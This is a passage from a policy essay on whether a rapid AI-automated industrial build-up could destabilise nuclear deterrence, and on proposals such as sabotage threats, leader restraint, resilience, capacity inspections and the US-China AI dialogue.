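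These arguments are strongest against the claim that an attacker could be certain of success. An attacker that already expected a nuclear war and wanted to limit the damage would not need certainty. Fearon's objection to missile defence also depends partly on other ways to deliver a bomb, such as Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo. A rival that had built none of these before a crisis would have to rely on its existing missiles.

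Pimpale's argument is weakest where it treats cost as the main obstacle. Cheap satellites might reveal more submarines, but a president still would not know whether the rival had found a way to fool the satellites. The case that deterrence would hold seems stronger for the large and varied arsenals of Russia and the United States than for a small arsenal that relies on one kind of weapon, because an attacker would have fewer problems to solve against the small arsenal.

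### Whether countermeasures would arrive in time

A threatened state has many possible countermeasures, but some take years to build. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to existing warheads usually take a decade. An industry that doubled its output every year would grow about 2,000-fold while its rival built that submarine. Generous and colleagues, who work at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that the United States could protect its present forces quickly enough if AI greatly accelerated science. They propose preparing a wide variety of other ways to retaliate, including designs that the United States has developed but never deployed.

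Other countermeasures are faster. The United States and Russia have warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles long before they could build new ones. States can also send more submarines to sea, disperse their missile trucks and build decoys. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of foreign navies.

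To estimate how much time such measures could gain, suppose the leader starts with 100 interceptors close enough to reach its rival's missiles and needs seven for each object it has to stop. The rival has 200 surviving warheads. It might do nothing, double its warheads every two and a half years as China recently did, add ten decoys to each warhead, or combine the build-up with decoys.

| Rival's response | Years until the leader has enough, if interceptors double yearly | If they double every 6 months |
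|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| More warheads | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Ten decoys per warhead | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| More warheads and decoys | 12.1 | 4.5 |

In this example, adding decoys gives the rival more time than adding warheads, and decoys would probably be easier to make. The rival could therefore respond with simple measures while it developed new submarines or missiles. The example assumes that the decoys work and that the rival starts at once. If the leader learned to recognise the decoys, the rival would lose most of the extra time immediately.

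Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether the leader gains capabilities faster than its rivals adapt. Rivals would notice new satellites and ocean sensors more easily than a sudden improvement in the software that analyses data the leader already collects. The danger to rivals could therefore be greatest if the leader spent years building sensors for apparently limited purposes and then found a much better way to combine their data.

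The Soviet Union faced a similar window of vulnerability from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy tracked its submarines better than the Soviets realised. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States could not have found them all at once, and the Soviet Union eventually made them quieter. With automated industry, discovering such a weakness and responding to it might take months instead of decades, but the rival could respond that quickly only if it had the factories to do so.

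### Fear of vulnerability and launch on warning

A state may act on fear even if its weapons are safe. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state which thinks its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent may feel it has to strike first. The state cannot inspect its rival's software, and its own generals have reason to assume the worst. Pimpale therefore expects the large projects he describes to increase tension before they are complete.

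The threatened state could adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. This protects missiles in silos, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide, because a missile takes less than half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China.

In 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more and judged the report to be false. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that the system had mistaken sunlight for missiles. The paper raises the concern that officers would find it harder to question an AI system whose reasoning they could not follow. Horowitz (2026) likewise warns of overconfidence in a launch-detection algorithm, because there is no large set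 of real nuclear attacks to train it on.

A build-up could raise the risk of an accidental nuclear launch, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a state has one serious false alarm every ten years and its officers believe one in a hundred. The chance of an accidental launch is then 0.1 percent a year, or about 0.5 percent over five years. If false alarms come every year and officers with less time to think believe one in twenty, the chance is 5 percent a year, or about 23 percent over five years. Conventional forces could cause some of the extra alarms, because large numbers of drones and missiles near a rival's launchers would produce more sensor data for the rival to misread. The rival also might not know whether an attack on its radars was meant to help a conventional campaign or to prepare a nuclear strike.

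Other defensive measures have similar drawbacks. Winter-Levy notes that trucks that drive faster to avoid detection have more accidents. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may let lower-ranking officers launch weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. According to Horowitz, Britain, China, France and the United States have said that they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. However, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that nuclear states have not agreed on what keeping a human in the loop means.

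A state that trusts its submarines to survive an attack has much less reason to launch on warning, because it can wait and still retaliate. Even a false belief that submarines are becoming easier to detect could therefore be dangerous. A leading state that sought only conventional superiority might likewise make itself less safe by building sensors and interceptors that looked like preparations for a first strike.

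### Seizing territory under a nuclear stalemate

Secure nuclear forces do not prevent every war. Strategists describe a stability-instability paradox, in which states that feel safe from nuclear war become more willing to fight limited conventional wars. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India recaptured most of them but kept its forces on its own side of the line. Pakistan's nuclear weapons may have encouraged its generals to take the risk, and both countries' weapons probably helped limit the fighting.

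A rapid build-up could make an attack more tempting by making a quick victory more likely. Suppose an attacker values an island at 10 units, and would lose 10 units if its invasion failed and another 1,000 if the invasion led to nuclear war. With a 50 percent chance of success, the possible gain and loss cancel out, so any risk of nuclear war makes an attack a bad choice. If new drones and missiles raise the chance of success to 90 percent, an invasion is worth 8 units on average before counting nuclear war. The attacker would then expect to gain from invading if it thought the risk of nuclear war was below 0.8 percent.

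That risk depends on how much the defender cares about the territory. A state facing conquest would have strong reason to use nuclear weapons, so a rival would have little incentive to attack its capital, even with overwhelming conventional superiority. The same state would be less likely to risk its cities over a remote island or a strip of borderland. Fearon therefore expects that the first states to use AI well in battle will gain an advantage mainly in disputes over marginal territory, or against opponents without nuclear weapons. He mentions Azerbaijan, which used drones to help take Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces.

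Taiwan is a harder case, because it has no nuclear weapons and its defence might depend on the United States. China cares deeply about the island, while the United States would have to decide how much risk to accept for a partner. Fearon worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. He and a colleague recommend protecting conventional missiles in the same way as nuclear ones, by putting them on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, so that enough survive to defeat the invasion.

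Mass production could also help the defender. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defence in conventional war because attackers have to cross open ground or water, where drones can find them. But a defender needs its drones in place when the invasion begins, and one that started its build-up late might not have enough. If the attacker took the territory within a week, the defender's factories would not have time to close the gap.

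Once an attacker holds disputed territory, the defender has to restart the fighting to take it back, and accept the nuclear risk of doing so. This gives a rising state a reason to strike when its lead in usable weapons is greatest. It also gives a state that is falling behind a reason to seize territory before its rival has built enough weapons to stop it.

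## What could keep a fast transition peaceful?

A government that expects to fall behind might attack because it fears how a stronger rival would behave, or because it can't tell how fast the rival is arming. A government that is ahead might try to dominate the others before they catch up. These dangers need different remedies. Nobody yet has AI that can replace human labour, or an industry that runs on such AI, so most existing proposals concern AI itself. Much of their logic also applies to factories.

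| Proposal | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage | One state may try to dominate the others |
| Restraint by the leader | Rivals may attack because they fear what the leader will do |
| Riding out the transition | A state may be too fragile to survive a rival's sudden advance |
| Limits on capacity | States arm because they don't know what rivals will soon be able to build |

### Threatened sabotage

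In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state would start with espionage. If it found a threatening project, it could secretly corrupt the AI's training, then launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and then bomb the data centre. As a last resort, it could attack many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each government would explain these steps in advance so that its rival did not mistake a cyberattack for the start of a general war.

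Large data centres are hard to protect from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and spies could still sabotage it during construction. They want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, which could help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

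RAND researcher Michael Mazarr, who doubts that either side could hit enough targets or recognise the right moment to attack, raises further objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A state close to building superintelligence would have reason to hurry, because superintelligence might let it block the attack. He also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Nuclear weapons kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides would always be ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence.

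*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that bombing would probably be unnecessary. Training an AI is unpredictable even without interference, so hackers could ruin a training run and leave few signs of sabotage. This makes sabotage easier but weakens deterrence, because a government that blames its failures on bad luck has no reason to stop trying.

Factories are much worse targets. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model for covert sabotage, disabled about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. An industry that doubled every year would replace the same share of its capacity in about two months. If saboteurs destroyed 10 percent of a rival's factories every year, its industry would still double in about 14 months instead of 12. To stop its growth, they would have to destroy about 69 factories a year for every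 100 it had. An attack on that scale would begin near the top of the MAIM ladder, and it would hit factories that made cars and medical equipment.

Sabotage might work better against something that many factories share. If they all ran on the same AI, a corrupted software update could stop them together, although their owners could reinstall a clean copy. The chip plants that supply them would take longer to replace. A rival could also sabotage the AI's development, before copies were running in thousands of places, but at that stage nobody would know whether the project would lead to an industrial explosion. The threat of such sabotage, known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), therefore seems more likely to delay automated industry than to deter a state from building it.

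### Restraint by the leader

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They admit this would be very hard if rivals were certain the United States would soon gain a decisive strategic advantage. A promise is easy to make, and a leader that planned to attack later would make the same one.

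A gesture that requires a sacrifice doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a preventive war would leave the leader with nothing. Without a war, a restrained leader expects 40 units of benefit from peaceful growth, and an aggressive one expects 100 from dominating its rivals. If giving up 30 units would prevent the war, both would do it, so rivals couldn't tell which kind of leader they faced. If it took 50, only the aggressive leader would do it. Patell and Guest therefore doubt that a leader can prove its restraint through sunk costs, which a state bears at once, or instalment costs, which it bears later whatever it does.

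They think penalties that depend on the leader's behavior are more likely to work. The leader could make a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken. But its voters might not punish it for betraying a foreign enemy, and a dominant state might not care what other governments thought. It could also put assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it attacked. If the aggressive leader in the example would get 40 units by keeping the peace and 100 by breaking it, a deposit of more than 60 would make peace the better choice. If it had a one-in-three chance of taking the deposit back by force, the deposit would have to exceed 90.

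Fast growth would quickly make such a deposit too small, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. One trillion dollars is about 3 percent of American output today, but it would be about 0.1 percent if output doubled every year for five years. They suggest keeping a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked another country. An automated economy could similarly place abroad the plants that made chips or precision gears for its robots. Such a deposit would grow with the economy, because the economy would depend on it, but few governments would willingly give another country that much leverage.

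The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Suppose a president sincerely promises restraint, and three years later the country can easily defeat any rival. By then the president may have come to enjoy that power, or a successor may be in office who never agreed with the promise. A compressed power transition might be over within one presidential term, which leaves less time for intentions to change during it, but any later president could still abandon restraint.

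Patell and Guest suggest making it harder to act on a change of mind. Congress could require consultation before any first strike, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI should behave. The Pentagon could also allow more oversight of its most secret weapons programmes. New rules for AI-designed weapons might backfire, though, if rivals took them as a sign that such weapons were on the way.

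A foreclosure guarantee would go further and make trampling impossible. For example, every American AI system might refuse to help design weapons for that purpose. Rivals would have to verify that nobody had removed this restriction and that the United States had no secret AI without it. Even then, the AI might invent a material or manufacturing method for peaceful purposes that engineers could later use in weapons.

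Patell and Guest also discuss K. Eric Drexler's idea of "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. These might reassure a neighbour that feared invasion by drones. They would be less reassuring to a nuclear rival, because the leader could attack with other weapons and then use the shields to stop the rival's retaliation.

Restraint looks more feasible when rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that it would then trample others. The overall risk of being trampled is 12.5 percent. If promises and new laws reduced the chance that the United States would abuse its advantage to 20 percent, the overall risk would fall to 5 percent. That might be enough to prevent an attack, particularly if Burdette and Demelash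 are right that preventive war is already unlikely.

Some Americans would object that their country should not make concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that avoiding a war benefits the United States too. In an industrial race, a more serious limitation is that their idea of restraint covers only threats to a country's survival. A leading country could keep its promise, outgrow everyone else and still win every dispute over trade or territory. Rivals that feared this kind of decline would have the same reason to attack as before.

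### Assurance and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would improve its intelligence about the other's progress. The United States would keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its data centres, infrastructure and society harder to cripple by dispersing, protecting and duplicating whatever they depend on.

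Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, about whether states should fortify their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a state which protected its AI would seem to be preparing a bid for dominance, while Mazarr thinks protection removes the temptation to attack the data centres. Both could be right at different times, because protection is more reassuring when two states are about equal than when one is pulling ahead and the other loses a way to slow it down.

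Mazarr's plan relies on superintelligence arriving unevenly and in many small steps, as he expects, so that no single moment gives one state an overwhelming advantage. This assumption would be less safe if industry doubled every year, because a state could fall from equality to a fourfold disadvantage in two years without any sudden breakthrough.

He acknowledges that leaders who expected a quick and decisive shift might be tempted to attack. But he notes that new discoveries take years to turn into manufactured products, which gives his view some support in the industrial case. The slow first doubling that Binder expects would also give governments a few years to carry out a plan like Mazarr's, if they started before the growth was obvious.

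### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) addresses the danger of an all-out race in which each side believes that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It models this approach on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, when "riding out" meant absorbing a nuclear attack and still being able to retaliate.

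Unlike most forms of restraint or inspection, this strategy does not depend on a rival's cooperation. It also works whether AGI arrives suddenly or slowly. A state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack to prevent it.

Countering a rival's weapons gets more expensive as the rival's industry grows. Suppose two states have equal output and each spends 5 percent of it on arms. One then doubles its output every year, still spending 5 percent on arms, while the other doesn't grow. To keep its rival from outspending it by more than four to one, the slower state would have to spend 10 percent of its output on arms after three years, 20 percent after four and 40 percent after five. Resilience would give the slower state a few years to automate its own industry, but it would still have to automate.

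A nuclear state might not need to match its rival's spending as long as it could still retaliate after an attack. A state without nuclear weapons or a strong ally would have little chance of getting safely through a transition in which it fell behind by a factor of eight or sixteen.

### What inspectors could count

None of these strategies limits how much industry a state may build. An agreement to limit industry would have to keep each side from racing to rearm as soon as it suspected the other, and it would have to cover things that inspectors could count.

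| Item | How inspectors could count it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Track precision gears as they leave the few firms that make them | A robot can move from a car line to a drone line |
| Electricity | Photograph power stations and meter large factories | Power use doesn't reveal what a factory makes |
| AI chips | License sales, check locations and watch data centres with sealed cameras | Older chips might be good enough for many robots |
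| Machine tools | Keep a register and fit sensors that lock a machine if someone moves it | Automated factories could build unregistered ones |
| Military explosives | Inspect chemical plants and deliveries of nitric acid | Fertiliser makers use nitric acid too |

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes that governments track chips the way they track enriched uranium, to keep the chips away from terrorists and smugglers.

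Secret factories would be easier to detect than their fast growth might suggest. Suppose an agreement freezes declared industry, and a cheater hides a factory complex with a thousandth of that capacity. If the hidden complex doubles every year, it takes ten years to equal the declared industry, and for most of that time it is too small to matter. By the time it is large enough to be dangerous, it uses so much electricity that it is easier to detect. A hidden industry that used 1 percent of American electricity would draw about 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

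Declared factories are a greater problem, because their owners could convert them to weapons production. One option is to limit only goods that are specific to weapons, such as military explosives, rocket motors and missile seekers. Civilian industry could then grow freely, but a state could comply for years while building an enormous industrial base, and then arm in months. Limiting the robots themselves would close this loophole, but countries would have to give up a lot of growth. If output could double every year, a country that accepted a one-year freeze would give up as much output as it now produces. Governments gave up nothing comparable when they limited battleships, which had no civilian use.

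### The Washington Naval Treaty and nuclear safeguards

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each in the long run and Japan 315,000, stopped nearly all new construction for ten years, and required the countries to scrap many ships. It needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in a large shipyard where foreign diplomats and journalists could hear about it.

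The Washington treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies soon competed by building more of them, until a second treaty limited cruisers in 1930. The Washington treaty also forbade governments to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion to warships, except by strengthening their decks for small guns. Japan built up reserve capacity in another way in the 1930s, with naval support ships that shipyards could quickly turn into aircraft carriers. It later converted several of them.

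Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and was free of the treaty's limits at the end of 1936. Its first new battleship, the *Yamato*, did not enter service until December 1941. Japan's rivals had seven years from the first warning, far longer than a state's rivals would have if it left an agreement on automated factories.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) face a problem closer to that of monitoring automated industry, because the same uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. They measure how much nuclear material each site holds and use seals and cameras to check that nobody removes any. They aim to notice within about a month if a state diverts 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, because the state could turn it into a weapon within weeks.

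An agreement on industrial capacity could use the same principle. Suppose states can tolerate a cheater that gets 20 percent ahead. If its arsenal doubles in time T, they have to discover the cheating and respond within:

T × log₂(1.2), or about 0.26 × T

This gives them about three months if arsenals double every year, and eight days if arsenals double every month. IAEA inspectors might meet the three-month deadline, but governments would need to agree on a response beforehand.

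Iraq exposed another weakness in nuclear safeguards. Before 1991, it pursued a bomb largely at undeclared sites while inspectors visited the declared ones. The IAEA later gained the right to visit more places in countries that agreed to broader inspections. Inspectors looking for undeclared automated industry would at least have physical signs to follow, such as power lines and ore shipments.

### Why inspections can make a state less safe

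In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough transparency to catch cheating, but the same information can help a rival plan an attack. If the transparency needed to catch cheating would leave a state too vulnerable to attack, the state is better off arming. They find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

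Suppose a state would lose 10 units from an arms race and 200 from a successful surprise attack. If inspections under an arms control agreement raise the chance of such an attack by 3 percentage points, the state's expected loss from them is 6 units, so the agreement is worthwhile. If they raise it by 7 points, the expected loss is 14 units and the state would rather arm.

Inspections of automated factories would involve the same trade-off, but some kinds of monitoring reveal less than others. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, signal delays could be used to verify a chip's location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is accurate enough to identify the country but much too imprecise to target a missile. They also suggest that an AI inspector could examine a site and report only whether it complied, although both sides would have to trust the AI. Dispersing factories would also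 help, because a state with thousands of them loses less by revealing where they are.

### Sharing the gains and staying level

The leader could instead make its growth less threatening by giving its rivals a share of its output. Suppose two states each produce 100 units a year, and one grows to 800 in three years while the other stands still. If the leader gave the follower a tenth of its output, the follower would have 180 units and the leader would still have 720. The follower might then prefer peace to a war that risked destroying the source of the transfers.

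The follower would also depend on the leader to keep paying. This is the commitment problem again, since a state eight times as large could stop whenever it liked. The leader could hand over robots and machine tools early, which would be hard to take back, but the follower would then have its own growing industry and could use it to arm.

Deliberately keeping rivals near parity could help keep a fast transition peaceful. If both economies double every year, keeping either from getting more than 50 percent ahead requires the leader to share its technology, or the follower to copy it, within about seven months. If they double every six months, that falls to about three and a half months. Patell and Guest mention a related proposal by other researchers to build limits into AI chips that would preserve a balance of power, even if one country would otherwise have moved far ahead.

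Organski and Kugler's few cases suggest that parity may be less dangerous when neither state is overtaking the other. But the leader would have reasons not to share its technology with a rival. Its companies would lose profits, and the rival might reinvest more and overtake it. Parity between two states would also not help the rest of the world, which could fall behind both.

### The US-China dialogue

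The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, though mainly its safety. China's commerce ministry said their first dialogue took place in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping later that month, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

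Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology."

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement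 after the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Even if both sides keep this promise, it would do little to slow a build-up, because automated factories could double the arsenal while a human still approved every major operation. The United States also tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so cooperation on safety has not ended competition over the inputs to automated industry.

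UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, says that the Chinese and US governments confirmed 27 November for the next session of their dialogue on artificial intelligence. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release an AI system.

Officials have not announced industrial capacity as a subject of the dialogue, and adding it would be difficult while Trump opposes any international regulation that might hold AI back. One advantage is that the dialogue takes place within the trade talks, where Bessent and He already deal with tariffs and investment. They could begin by exchanging yearly figures for robots, machine tools and new power stations. Limits on arms production would also require military officials and some form of inspection.
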